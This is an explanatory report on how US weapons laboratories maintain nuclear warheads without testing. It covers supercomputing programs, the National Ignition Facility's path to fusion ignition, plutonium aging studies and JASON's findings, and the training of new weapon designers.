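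El Capitan took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in November 2024. It lost the lead in June 2026 to LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, and was still second in November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The Chinese news article *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) gives their speeds as 2.198 exaflops for LineShine and 1.809 for El Capitan. It also reports that only 27 new systems joined the November list, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, and that the organizers see new hardware going into AI data centers. Those data centers now have far more computing power than the weapons laboratories. In the 1990s the laboratories could influence what a struggling industry built, but they now have to compete with much richer customers for that influence.

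### The university centers

ASCI also needed people with scientific training that few universities offered. In July 1997 the Energy Department chose five universities, from about 80 initial proposals, to set up simulation centers, each with $4 million to $5 million a year for at least five years. Stanford simulated gas turbine engines and the University of Illinois simulated solid-fuel rockets. The University of Utah worked on accidental fires and explosions, the California Institute of Technology on materials under shock, and the University of Chicago on exploding stars.

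The program chose unclassified problems about as complicated as a nuclear weapon. An exploding star, like a warhead, involves processes that differ greatly in size and duration, and a code has to handle them together. Students could therefore learn the methods and publish their results without seeing weapons data. Specialists from all three laboratories advised each center throughout the year, and outside reviewers examined its work every fall. Richard Watson, who helped run the arrangement for Livermore, said the universities tended to slip back into working within single departments without the reviews.

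By 2005 all five universities had created programs in computational simulation, some of them leading to degrees. The stated goals had included stronger training in the fields ASCI needed and closer ties between universities and the laboratories. The new programs are good evidence that the field grew, but weaker evidence that graduates took laboratory jobs. ASCI also started 13 smaller three-year university projects in fiscal year 1999, then ended some in 2001 and the rest in 2002 when money was short. The five large centers survived, and in 2005 the program decided to hold a new competition for their successors.

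### The civilian field closest to the weapons

Among the laboratories' civilian activities, computing had the most in common with weapons work. Christensen proposed in 1992 that the laboratories develop simulation for weapons and apply the same techniques, on separate unclassified computers, to problems such as car design. The department then paid for the start of ASCI Red with $15 million from a fund for sharing technology with industry, which it could use because the machine would serve both weapons and civilian work.

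The weapons program and civilian science shared methods and used closely related machines. Livermore installed Sierra in 2018, and the Department of Energy's civilian science office bought Sierra's sister machine, Summit, for open research. A code for a warhead, a star or the climate divides the system into cells and steps it forward in time, and its users must show that it matches observations.

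People could move between these activities without learning a new trade. David Nowak designed weapons at Livermore before he became one of ASCI's leaders, and Larzelere credits him with winning over other designers because he understood their work. Weigand had done research for Westinghouse and General Motors before he joined Sandia. In 2005 three Los Alamos scientists used BlueGene/L to simulate a shock wave passing through a copper cube of 160 billion atoms, and presented the work at an open conference. A weapons scientist could therefore do publishable work with the same skills and equipment, which is a considerable advantage for a laboratory trying to retain people whose main work is secret. These examples do not show how common such moves were.

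Industry also benefited. The Advanced Simulation and Computing Program's *25 Years of Accomplishments* (2023) credits the program with early funding for InfiniBand, which connects the processors in many supercomputers, and with investments that led to Lustre, a file system that most major computing centers use. Sandia's Red Storm, the successor to ASCI Red, became the model for a successful line of commercial Cray computers. Engineers use a commercial version of Livermore's DYNA3D, which simulates how structures deform, to test designs ranging from beer cans to cars in collisions, but the original code dates from the early 1980s, before ASCI. Most of this evidence comes from the program itself, and cheap microprocessors would have transformed supercomputing in any case. The program is better credited with speeding up that change and keeping several manufacturers interested in large machines.

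### Beyond the tested range

Critics doubted from the start that better computers could solve the basic problem. In 1996 Sandia's director, Paul Robinson, told Congress that scientists still did not understand some aspects of nuclear explosive design "at the level of physical principles". Floyd Spence, chairman of the House National Security Committee, questioned in a report whether anyone could therefore simulate them at all.

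An invented example shows why the objection matters. Suppose tests of a device at settings 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 0, 1 and 2. The formula y = x fits all three results exactly. So does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at each of those settings. At setting 3, the first formula predicts 3 and the second predicts 9. A faster computer cannot show which is right without a measurement at 3 or an independent reason to believe one of the formulas. The Foster panel's worry about aging applies here too, since a code whose parameters were tuned to match the whole archive could still be wrong about a 50-year-old warhead. Similarly, the best codes suggested that Livermore's giant laser could ignite fusion, but for years it failed to do so.

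The laboratories responded by looking for independent reasons to trust their simulations. Simulations of individual atoms, such as the copper study, can predict how a material behaves from basic physics, without parameters fitted to past nuclear tests. Laboratory experiments can then check those predictions under some of the conditions inside a weapon. The Advanced Simulation and Computing Program reports that three-dimensional simulations now regularly replace two-dimensional ones in assessments, removing many errors caused by assuming symmetry.

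The program's best example of a successful prediction is the B61-12, a modernized gravity bomb. Engineers used simulations to fit the bomb to the F-35 fighter well before the aircraft was available, and flight tests later confirmed the results. This is evidence that the codes can predict something new about the bomb's engineering, which people can still test, but not that they can predict the nuclear explosion.

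This gap in the evidence matters more as the program's work changes. For most of its history, the program supported repairs to weapons that the laboratories had already tested. In 2023 its director, Thuc Hoang, wrote that it would have to help develop weapons that "could be very different from those in the current stockpile". The 2002 National Academies committee doubted that the laboratories could develop such weapons without tests.

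### Artificial intelligence in the codes

NNSA now combines simulation with AI and machine learning to design, certify, sustain and assess nuclear weapons, according to GAO's July 2026 report. The report also named AI as one of the technologies that might change NNSA's priorities for new facilities. In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use supercomputers at the national laboratories and private companies to speed up AI and scientific research.

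Physicists often use machine learning as a fast substitute for a slow simulation code. They run the full simulation many times with slightly different inputs, then train a model to predict the results. The trained model can predict results for new inputs in a fraction of the time. This would suit weapons work, where analysts need many runs to learn how much a small change in a material or a dimension affects performance, and therefore how large the uncertainty is. But the model also reproduces the code's errors, and it is least reliable for inputs unlike those in its training. Running it many times can show how much the answer depends on the inputs, but gives no new evidence that the original equations were right.

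## Laser fusion and plutonium aging experiments

Only experiments can provide new evidence about whether the equations are right. Since 1992 the laboratories have built machines that reproduce parts of a nuclear explosion, and they have studied plutonium directly to learn how it changes with age. The best-known machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at Livermore. The weapons program keeps most of its judgments secret, but NIF's backers publicly predicted what the laser would do and by when, and it met their goal ten years late.

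### How the laser works

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a gold cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser, called a hohlraum. In GAO's April 2010 description, the beams heat the cylinder's inner wall until it gives off X-rays, which burn off the surface of a peppercorn-sized capsule in the middle. The recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward. The capsule holds a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. If it shrinks fast and evenly to about one forty-thousandth of its original size, the fuel passes 100 million degrees Celsius and its nuclei fuse. Each fusion releases a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, which can heat the fuel around it and spread the reaction.

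Scientists define ignition as a fusion reaction that releases at least as much energy as the laser light delivers to the target. Delivering that light takes about a hundred times as much energy, as GAO noted in 2025, so a NIF shot that ignites still uses far more energy than it produces.

Small flaws can prevent ignition. The beams turn the hohlraum's inner wall into charged gas, which can deflect the incoming light and leave the X-rays too weak or uneven. Roughness on the capsule grows during the implosion until fingers of capsule material reach into the fuel and cool it. Designers relied on simulations to judge how much of each effect a target could tolerate.

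### A deadline and a wrong prediction

Construction of the National Ignition Facility began in 1997 and ended in March 2009, at a cost of $3.5 billion. This excludes much of the work needed for ignition, which NNSA managed separately from 2005 as the National Ignition Campaign. By 2010 the campaign's budget had grown from $1.6 billion to more than $2 billion, and its end date had slipped a year, to September 2012. GAO blamed weak management. For example, NNSA had allowed Livermore to move essential items, such as concrete doors to protect staff from radiation, out of the construction project and into the campaign.

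The campaign's main target came in eight versions with different capsule materials. According to *Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022), a study of why NIF's targets underperformed, designers expected seven of the eight to yield more than 5 megajoules, nearly three times the energy the laser was built to deliver. (A megajoule is roughly the energy in half a pound of TNT.) But JASON, a group of independent scientists that has long advised the government, said in 2005 and 2009 that ignition in 2010 was unlikely.

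JASON also wanted a standing committee of outside experts to help choose the experiments. Livermore took four years to set one up, picked the members itself and had them report to its own director. Only one of the 13 had significant experience designing nuclear weapons, although supporting the weapons program was NIF's main purpose.

By the summer of 2012 the laser was working superbly, but the targets were not igniting. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarized the views of ten outside experts for the Energy Department. The best result was 0.1 on an index where 1.0 corresponds to a yield of one megajoule. The X-rays were driving the capsule less effectively than the codes predicted. To match the data, modelers had to apply a correction of up to 60 percent that varied during the shot, the kind of adjustable "knob" that the supercomputing program had set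 out to eliminate. Better data on the capsule material had just cut the correction to about 20 percent. Capsule material was also mixing into the fuel at implosion speeds above 300 kilometers a second, and the design called for 370.

The reviewers worried most that the codes had become "of limited utility" for choosing the next experiments. They rated ignition by the end of the year "highly unlikely", and the campaign ended on September 30 without it. Results had improved about a hundredfold but were still about a factor of ten short, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition* (2012). Christopher Deeney, an NNSA official, admitted that NIF would have achieved ignition by then if the codes had been accurate. Ignition had taken about 80 percent of NIF's time over the previous two years, and NNSA now gave more than half of the facility's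 shots to other experiments.

The agency's expectations kept falling. In 2016 it wrote that the question was whether NIF could ignite in its existing form, no longer when it would, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). The agency blamed codes that left out necessary physics and "a failed approach to scientific program management".

Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* quotes a second review panel that called it "often unrealistic" to demand a particular discovery by a particular time at a particular cost. That is a fair point about planning, but without a deadline and a numerical target, Livermore could have described the same results as steady progress, and the weakness of the codes would have been much easier to overlook.

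### Ten years of changes

*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) lists the main changes the designers then made. Reshaping the laser pulse made the implosion more stable, and in 2013 alpha particles measurably heated the fuel for the first time. The team switched from plastic capsules to diamond ones and put less gas in the hohlraum, which reduced beam deflection. Larger capsules absorbed more of the energy, and by late 2020 the fuel was heating itself strongly.

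In August 2021 a NIF shot produced 1.35 megajoules, about 70 percent of the laser energy. Attempts to repeat it gave lower yields because the design was extremely sensitive to tiny differences between targets. Livermore then raised the laser's energy, which allowed a slightly thicker capsule that tolerated more defects. On December 5, 2022, NIF delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target that released 3.15 megajoules, the first ignition in any laboratory.

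| Shot | Laser energy in (megajoules) | Fusion energy out (megajoules) | Energy out divided by energy in |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

The April 2025 shot was still the record in March 2026. It used the same improved target design as the February shot, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the better result to a higher-quality target and improved delivery of the laser energy. The two shots were nominally similar and six weeks apart, but their yields differed by more than 3 megajoules.

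### Forecasting with odds

Before the 2022 shot, Livermore scientists put credible odds on the result, which the 2012 campaign had not managed. They could measure quantities such as the number of neutrons and the size of the hot core in each shot, but they could not directly observe all the flaws behind those measurements. Kustowski and colleagues used measurements from the 2021 shot and its repeats to infer which combinations of flaws, including uneven X-rays and stray capsule material, could have produced them.

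The analysis takes about a million trial calculations, so the team replaced the full simulation code with a neural network trained on about 30,000 simulations. This gave them a statistical description of what tends to go wrong at NIF. They then ran a few dozen simulations of the new design, adjusted the network to match them, and calculated how the design would perform with the same range of flaws.

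Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts the probability of ignition at 50.2 percent for the new design and 17.3 percent for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 and 7 percent, so the estimates depended noticeably on the details of the method. The team showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot, and the public learned of it afterward.

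One success at even odds is weak evidence that the odds were right. Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team, said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." A better test is to count how often the results of many shots fall inside the range to which the model gives a 50 percent chance. About half of them should. If nearly all do, the scientists are underconfident, and if few do, they are overconfident. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same design agreed with their predictions, though a year's worth of shots is still a small sample. A refined model gives the 2022 shot a 74 percent chance, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, but that figure is a weaker test because the modelers already knew the result.

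### What the failure taught the experts

David Crandall, who wrote up the 2012 review and had helped oversee NIF, argued in 2016 that the wrong prediction had been "extremely important to the weapons program" because it made weapons scientists more cautious about extrapolating from old nuclear tests. He had reason to look for value in an expensive failure, but the change in practice supports him. Designers had stopped listing expected yields and started giving a range of outcomes with probabilities, based on a record of what had gone wrong before.

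*Cloud and Microjet Mix* modeled the 2021 shot with a simple code that assumed perfect symmetry and calculated a yield of 13.9 megajoules, about ten times the real one. Much of the skill in the field is knowing how far the actual yield will fall short of such a calculation, and people learn that by seeing their own predictions fail.

Nuclear testing used to give warhead designers this kind of correction. NIF restored some of it, but for fusion targets. Deeney said in 2012 that the failure raised no concern about the stockpile, because the laboratories could check their weapons codes against the large archive of nuclear tests. The fusion codes had no such archive, and their failure suggests that the weapons codes may also be wrong about aging or redesigned warheads, which the archive covers less well.

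The evidence on recruitment is thinner. In Brunton (2026), published in *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director lists developing the next generation of scientists and engineers among its priorities for the coming decade. University researchers get some of the laser's time, and their 2026 projects include studies of the surroundings of black holes and the nuclear reactions inside massive stars. The users' meeting that February drew more than 150 people, including students, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). Staff can also earn a public reputation there. Humbird and two colleagues won a presidential award for early-career scientists, whereas a designer who correctly judges a warhead's margin can tell almost nobody. These opportunities make the laboratory a more attractive place to work, but they do not show how many fusion scientists go on to work on warheads.

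### Does the laser say anything about weapons?

Stephen Bodner, who once ran the laser fusion program at the US Naval Research Laboratory, predicted in 1995 that instabilities would keep NIF from igniting. By 2016 he considered himself vindicated. He also objected that the temperatures, pressures, densities and radiation inside a NIF target are fundamentally different from those in a weapon. He said that extrapolating from one to the other would be "outrageously irresponsible". NIF's ignition in 2022 disproved his prediction but did not resolve his objection to extrapolating from NIF targets to weapons.

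Crandall replied that scientists could use NIF without treating a target as a tiny bomb. The neutrons from a shot can test particular parts of the weapons codes, and experiments at NIF had already produced important information about plutonium under high pressure. Neither use depends on ignition. However, NNSA and Livermore officials told GAO in 2010 that only ignition experiments could settle some major uncertainties about how weapons perform, particularly as they age.

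On October 1, 2025, Livermore used ignition to expose small samples of plutonium, from an old pit and a newly made one, to the neutrons of a 3.6-megajoule shot. The aim was to learn whether the W87-1, a warhead now in development, would withstand the radiation of a nearby nuclear explosion. Brunton describes the shot as support for certifying the warhead's survivability. It tested whether the material could withstand a hostile environment, a narrower question than whether the warhead would produce its full yield.

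NNSA's goals partly support Bodner's doubt. In its documents, the agency calls for a future machine that yields more than 200 megajoules, over 20 times NIF's record, to close significant gaps in what scientists can study under weapon conditions. In April 2026 it approved the next stage of a project to raise NIF's laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules (NNSA 2026). Livermore hopes the upgrade will bring yields above 30 megajoules by the early 2030s. GAO put the project's cost at $535 million to $1 billion.

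Meanwhile, the existing machine is wearing out. GAO found in 2025 that NNSA had long put experiments ahead of maintenance. In fiscal year 2023, NIF completed 311 of its 380 planned shots. Delayed funding for repairs then allowed debris to damage the laser's final optics, and Livermore temporarily cut the maximum energy to 1.9 megajoules. The repair plan costs about $302 million. To help preserve what its operators know, the laboratory has also used AI to make more than 98,000 problem reports from 22 years of operations searchable.

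### Why plutonium might weaken with age

NIF creates extreme conditions for a few billionths of a second, while the plutonium in a pit changes over decades. Most pits in the stockpile are at least 30 years old, and large-scale pit production ended when the Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989.

Each year about one in 30,000 atoms of plutonium-239 decays into uranium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. After 60 years that comes to about one atom in 500. The added uranium does not matter much, but each decay also emits an alpha particle and makes the new uranium atom recoil, and both knock neighboring atoms out of place. Scientists worried that enough of this damage might change the plutonium in a pit from one crystal form to another and crack the pit. The alpha particles also become helium, which might collect in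 tiny bubbles and weaken the metal.

A small change in the pit could matter a great deal, because a primary that delivers too little energy fails to ignite the secondary. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) therefore defines the end of a pit's lifetime as the point when aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin in its particular weapon. The same metal could last longer in a warhead with a large margin than in one with a small margin. Some of the aging damage is also reversed as displaced atoms settle back into place.

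### Testing old plutonium

The laboratories can measure plutonium from old pits, but no pit is old enough to show what happens after a century. So they also make samples in which damage accumulates faster than it does naturally. If damage accumulated ten times as fast, a sample would collect a century's worth in ten years. These samples don't perfectly match naturally aged plutonium because they have less time to heal between decays. Researchers therefore compare the two kinds at ages where they overlap before relying on the artificially aged samples at greater ages.

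Measurements of this kind show how strength, compressibility and other properties change, but not how those changes affect an implosion. To study that, scientists run subcritical experiments about 1,000 feet underground in Nevada. By testing both new and aged plutonium, they can look for differences that matter and check the codes against the results.

Two new instruments should make these experiments much more informative. Scorpius, an X-ray machine, will take a series of images of the plutonium in the last stages of an implosion, and Zeus will measure the rate of the nuclear chain reaction. When GAO reviewed the project in 2023, NNSA needed both instruments by 2030 and expected to pay $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion, HSToday reported. By July 2026, GAO put the cost at about $3.3 billion, and NNSA did not expect to finish the $2.2 billion Scorpius part until fiscal year 2033.

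In 2021 NNSA started a ten-year plan to study plutonium aging, which GAO reported would cost about $1 billion. The laboratories are due to deliver updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal year 2030, but because of the delay, on the present schedule they will not have the machine that was meant to provide some of the best evidence. JASON thought that a revised set of experiments could still reduce the uncertainty in time. It urged NNSA to run the new subcritical experiments before 2030 if possible, and no later than 2035.

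### What JASON concluded

In a 2006 assessment of pit lifetimes, JASON concluded that "most primary types have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" (quoted in Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*). Tests up to 2010 found no decline in the properties that matter to a weapon's performance. After 2010, experiments began to show some effects of aging in both stockpile-age and artificially aged plutonium.

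JASON returned to the subject in a short letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress the following April. It saw no impending problem, but judged that the laboratories had not given plutonium aging enough priority over the previous decade, perhaps partly because of the reassuring 2006 finding. JASON also warned that the codes might be outside their range of validity when used to assess old pits. It urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible", and noted that even under the most favorable circumstances the stockpile would come to include some 80-year-old pits.

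The March 2026 study was more reassuring. After five years of the new research plan, JASON found that plutonium properties were changing gradually, at a level that did "not call into question present weapons performance". It still wanted NNSA to establish pit production, which "may be needed to provide options" if aging caused problems later. The unclassified summary gave no date or quantity for production.

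In both its 2019 letter and its 2026 study, JASON said that the weapons were sound at the time and that it wanted the country to be able to make pits. Its 2019 advice was to do so as a precaution. NNSA adopted its plan for a second pit factory, at Savannah River, in 2018 and expects to finish the factory between late 2031 and mid-2035, about 13 to 17 years later. If inspections could give ten years' warning of a serious loss of margin, a government that waited for the warning before it started building would be unable to replace the failing pits for three to seven years. Starting early can be sensible even if the failure is unlikely, especially when research on the risk has lagged.

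By 2026 the research had partly caught up, so the insurance was less urgent. How much to spend on it, and how quickly, depends on costs and military plans that JASON does not consider in its summary.

Both sides of the argument over new pits have overstated these findings. NNSA partly justified its production plans with the 2019 letter, although JASON had reported no current problem in it. In *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists took the 2026 study to mean that aging poses no risk to the existing stockpile. JASON's statement covered only present performance. It said that reliable predictions needed more experiments, and it cautioned against relying on statistical analysis of historical data not collected for that purpose. The Union has a stronger case for its narrower point that aging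 does not currently explain the hurry and that NNSA also wants the new pits for new warheads.

### The dispute over the 2026 summary

Congress had ordered the 2026 study, but NNSA controlled its release. Even the two-page unclassified summary carried a notice restricting it to the agency and its contractors, on the grounds that it concerned critical technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists accused NNSA of trying to keep the summary from the public. According to Liang, the agency released the summary on August 7, 2026, more than four months after JASON finished the study, and the Union welcomed the release of an unredacted version the following week.

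The delay came while NNSA was asking Congress for tens of billions of dollars for pit production, and JASON's findings weakened one of NNSA's arguments for the money. JASON's advice is valuable because its members do not depend on the weapons program for their careers. Outsiders can now read JASON's conclusions, but in September NNSA was still withholding the full report, which contains the evidence other scientists would need to check them.

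## Training designers who have never seen a test

A small group of warhead designers ultimately judges whether an aging pit still leaves its weapon enough margin. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, reports one insider's estimate that the United States had about 80 of them at most, around 1976, and about 50 good ones in the late 1980s. Since 1992 the laboratories have had to train new designers without nuclear tests, while the people who could teach them have grown old.

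### A skill that could die out

The estimate comes from an essay that Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, wrote with Graham Spinardi and first published in 1995. They argued that weapons design depends partly on tacit knowledge, as riding a bicycle does, and so disputed the common belief that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They accepted that belief for knowledge that people have written down and copied widely. But if nobody designed or built a weapon for perhaps two generations, the tacit skill might disappear, and engineers who still had the drawings would in effect have to invent the bomb again.

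Their first evidence came from the Manhattan Project. In a summary for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join wartime Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty people, most of them current or retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, and kept to unclassified matters. The designers said that years of calculations and tests had given them a feel for what would work and for which parts of a computer code to trust. One had tried to put it all into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". They said a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Much of this judgment went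 into small decisions. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system from production staff asking whether a part with a nick or a scratch would do.

Colleagues criticized a design fiercely before anyone tested it. A Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that criticism of their ideas had left men in tears.

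The essay's remaining evidence is how other countries got the bomb. If written knowledge were enough, latecomers should have built it much faster than the Americans did, but they took longer.

| Country | Program began | First test | Years | Help with weapon design from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed description from a spy, Klaus Fuchs |
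| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Its own scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known contact with an earlier design team |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Scraps that Soviet advisers left behind |

Both the Soviet and the British teams set out to copy an American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. British planners expected all their atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 they had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Livermore, in the United States, also struggled. It could read Los Alamos's files when it opened in 1952, but the two laboratories were on poor terms and few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, one of which left the tower that held the device standing. They failed partly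 because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

These histories are weaker evidence than they seem. Each country also had to build an industry to produce nuclear material, so the total time each program took does not show how long design alone would have taken. The pace also depended on money and urgency. The first tests of the overseas programs all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the theory that design skill is hard to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede most of this. They add that any later program would know the task was possible and could buy computers and equipment the pioneers lacked. They could not rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon. Tacit knowledge also seemed to matter less in the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs, which three of the four countries that followed the United States took faster than the Americans had.

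The interviews may also be biased, because designers had an interest in saying that only experienced designers could be trusted, and many of them opposed a test ban. However, laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who had every reason to stress what their codes could do. Most interviewees had worked on highly refined warheads with thin margins, where judgment matters most. Their accounts are good evidence about maintaining the American stockpile, which consists of such warheads, but poor evidence about whether someone could rebuild a crude bomb. The essay's case for "uninvention" is therefore speculative, but later experience has supported its narrower claim that the stockpile depends on skills that lapse without practice. The clearest confirmation came when production workers had to relearn how to make a classified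 material called Fogbank.

The present testing moratorium has lasted 34 years, and a much shorter one, from 1958 to 1961, had already affected designers' judgment. Veterans of the earlier moratorium told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their calculations more as it went on, especially after some senior staff left. One recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how aging affected some weapons.

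### The commission of 1999

Congress was worried about the same loss. In its defense acts for fiscal years 1997 and 1998, it created the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise and asked for a plan to recruit and keep the staff who would maintain the stockpile without underground tests. Henry Chiles, a retired admiral who had commanded the country's strategic nuclear forces, chaired the eight-member commission. Its members visited every site, held about 75 focus groups with more than 1,000 people and met at least 100 workers in private. They also surveyed about 10,700 scientists, engineers, technicians and officials, and 5,733 replied.

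The commission found that managers had shrunk the weapons complex as many businesses do, by hiring less and paying older workers to retire early. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge hired 60 people into the weapons program and lost more than 1,200. Across the eight sites, the workforce fell by about 23 percent after 1993. These methods are bad for a trade that people learn by apprenticeship, because experienced teachers leave and few pupils arrive to learn from them, though they are a humane way for an ordinary business to cut costs.

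By 1999 more than 34 percent of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with slightly over 20 percent of the country's scientists and engineers. Among the nuclear designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, more than 60 percent were between 50 and 65. The commission reported wide agreement that a new designer had to work with experienced designers for five or more years to become fully independent, so a 60-year-old designer who planned to retire at 65 would have had to start training a successor immediately.

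Respondents to the survey rated the importance of 24 features of a job from 1 to 10. Interesting and challenging work scored highest, at 8.8, and benefits, job security, salary and respectful treatment all scored about the same. The chance to make a nationally important contribution scored 7.1. Respondents rated how well their employers provided job security at 6.1 on average, and those at the Kansas City plant gave 3.4. Only 44 percent of staff under 30 intended to do weapons work until they retired, compared with 84 percent of those over 51. About a third said that nobody other than their boss or people already doing similar jobs could cover for them during a long sabbatical. The chance to publish meant little to most workers but scored 7.3 among those with doctorates, who had the most to lose from secrecy. The answers are least reliable for Y-12, the site with the most extreme losses,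 where only 21 percent of the staff replied.

Recruiters faced a strong economy, with fewer than 2 percent of college graduates unemployed. They could hire only US citizens for classified work, and foreign students made up between a third and two-fifths of graduate enrollment in the relevant fields. New hires sometimes spent long periods on unrelated unclassified work while waiting for security clearances. After years with little hiring, students often knew only the laboratories' names.

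The commission's 12 recommendations covered far more than hiring.

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| National commitment | 1. Assure staff that their mission will remain vital |
| Program management | 2. Complete a long-term plan for extending the life of the weapons |
| | 3. Strengthen the partnership between the Energy and Defense Departments |
| | 4. Improve coordination between the laboratories |
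| | 5. Modernize the production plants and cut their excess space |
| | 6. Set clear lines of authority within the Energy Department |
| Personnel | 7. Plan the replacement of essential skills |
| | 8. Give contractors more freedom over pay and benefits |
| | 9. Expand training and career planning |
| | 10. Make more use of former employees |
| Oversight | 11. Create a permanent advisory committee |
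| | 12. Strengthen oversight by Congress |

Only four of the commission's 12 recommendations concern personnel policy. The commission thought that good people would avoid a program that looked as if it were closing, whatever it paid, so the members put much of their effort into budgets, plans and public commitments. They predicted a talent crisis within 15 years unless hiring picked up, though they did not think the program was already in crisis.

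### Replacing the final exam

The commission concluded that without nuclear tests as the final check on designers, the laboratories had to rely entirely on the reviews that had once come before a test. It wanted the reviewers to be senior people from both design laboratories who had test experience and no stake in the work, and it considered retirees especially valuable. The commission also proposed a paid reserve of former weapons workers who would keep their clearances and return for a week or two each year to do real work beside current staff. The idea came from the military, which pays reservists to maintain rare skills.

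Retirees could also train newcomers, which would ease the load on a staff that might be too small to teach while doing its own work. This would succeed only if the retirees were willing to teach. Some current employees complained that returning retirees wanted to do the work themselves.

Los Alamos had already begun to teach weapons design more formally through its Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies (TITANS), which opened in 1996. In 1999 the commission noted that nobody had critically assessed the curriculum or decided how to measure success. According to *Learning the business* (Laird, 2025), 10 to 15 staff members from the laboratory's theoretical design and computational physics divisions now spend up to 20 hours a week on the course for three years. They arrive as physicists, engineers, chemists or materials scientists, and none has a background in every field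 that weapons physics needs.

Much of the course teaches students to distrust simulations. Joyce Guzik, one of its three deans, wants students to estimate an answer by reasoning before they run the code, and to check the result against a rough hand calculation. In the final year each student picks a current or possible future problem with a weapon, writes a thesis on it and defends it before a panel that can fail them. The course gives students practice in the skeptical habits that faded during the first moratorium. The defense has a weakness as a substitute for testing, because the panel can judge whether a student reasons as experienced designers do, but a student who shares the panel's mistakes will pass.

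Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022) describes using data from non-nuclear experiments to check designers' judgment and to train the next generation. A designer who predicts the result of a subcritical experiment can be proved wrong in front of colleagues, as designers once were by nuclear tests in Nevada. But subcritical experiments cover only part of what happens in a nuclear explosion, and the laboratories run few of them.

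Archiving has continued alongside the teaching. In 1999 the commission could not tell whether the effort to record old designs and test data had enough priority, money or staff. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) lists its National Security Research Center, a classified library, among the ways it now preserves weapons knowledge. The laboratory says that almost all of its weapons education took place face to face until recently, but it is now moving some teaching online, and TITANS is part of one of the pilot programs. Jocelyn Widmer, who leads the change, says that staff fresh from graduate school expect digital material. Online courses should work well for the equations and the history but less well, if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, for the judgment that students pick up from arguing with someone who has been wrong before.

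### Design work as practice

Apprentices also need something to work on. The commission found that the end of new development hurt weapons engineers more than the end of testing, because they could still test the non-nuclear parts they made. Under the old system, they had regularly taken a weapon from idea to finished product. The commission recommended that the laboratories keep up exploratory design projects, and pointed to a joint project with the Navy that would exercise almost the whole process of designing a warhead and integrating its parts. In his Senate testimony that October, *Statement by Henry G. Chiles Jr*, Chiles (1999) also asked that designers be free to work on new designs "for training and infusion of new ideas".

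Three later programs put the idea into practice. One was the Reliable Replacement Warhead, the sturdier design for which Congress had the laboratories compete. NNSA valued it partly as training, because designers at Los Alamos and Livermore had to defend rival proposals against each other, as their predecessors had done. NNSA chose Livermore's concept in 2007. Congress then refused to fund further work, and the Obama administration dropped the project in 2009. By then the designers had completed the early stages of a real design, but they never had to turn it into hardware.

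In 2015 Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which requires NNSA to keep exercising all the skills needed to design, certify and produce a weapon. The law also calls for passing direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. Projects can go as far as prototypes and flight tests without leading to a weapon in the stockpile, which makes the program the closest the government has come to funding practice for its own sake.

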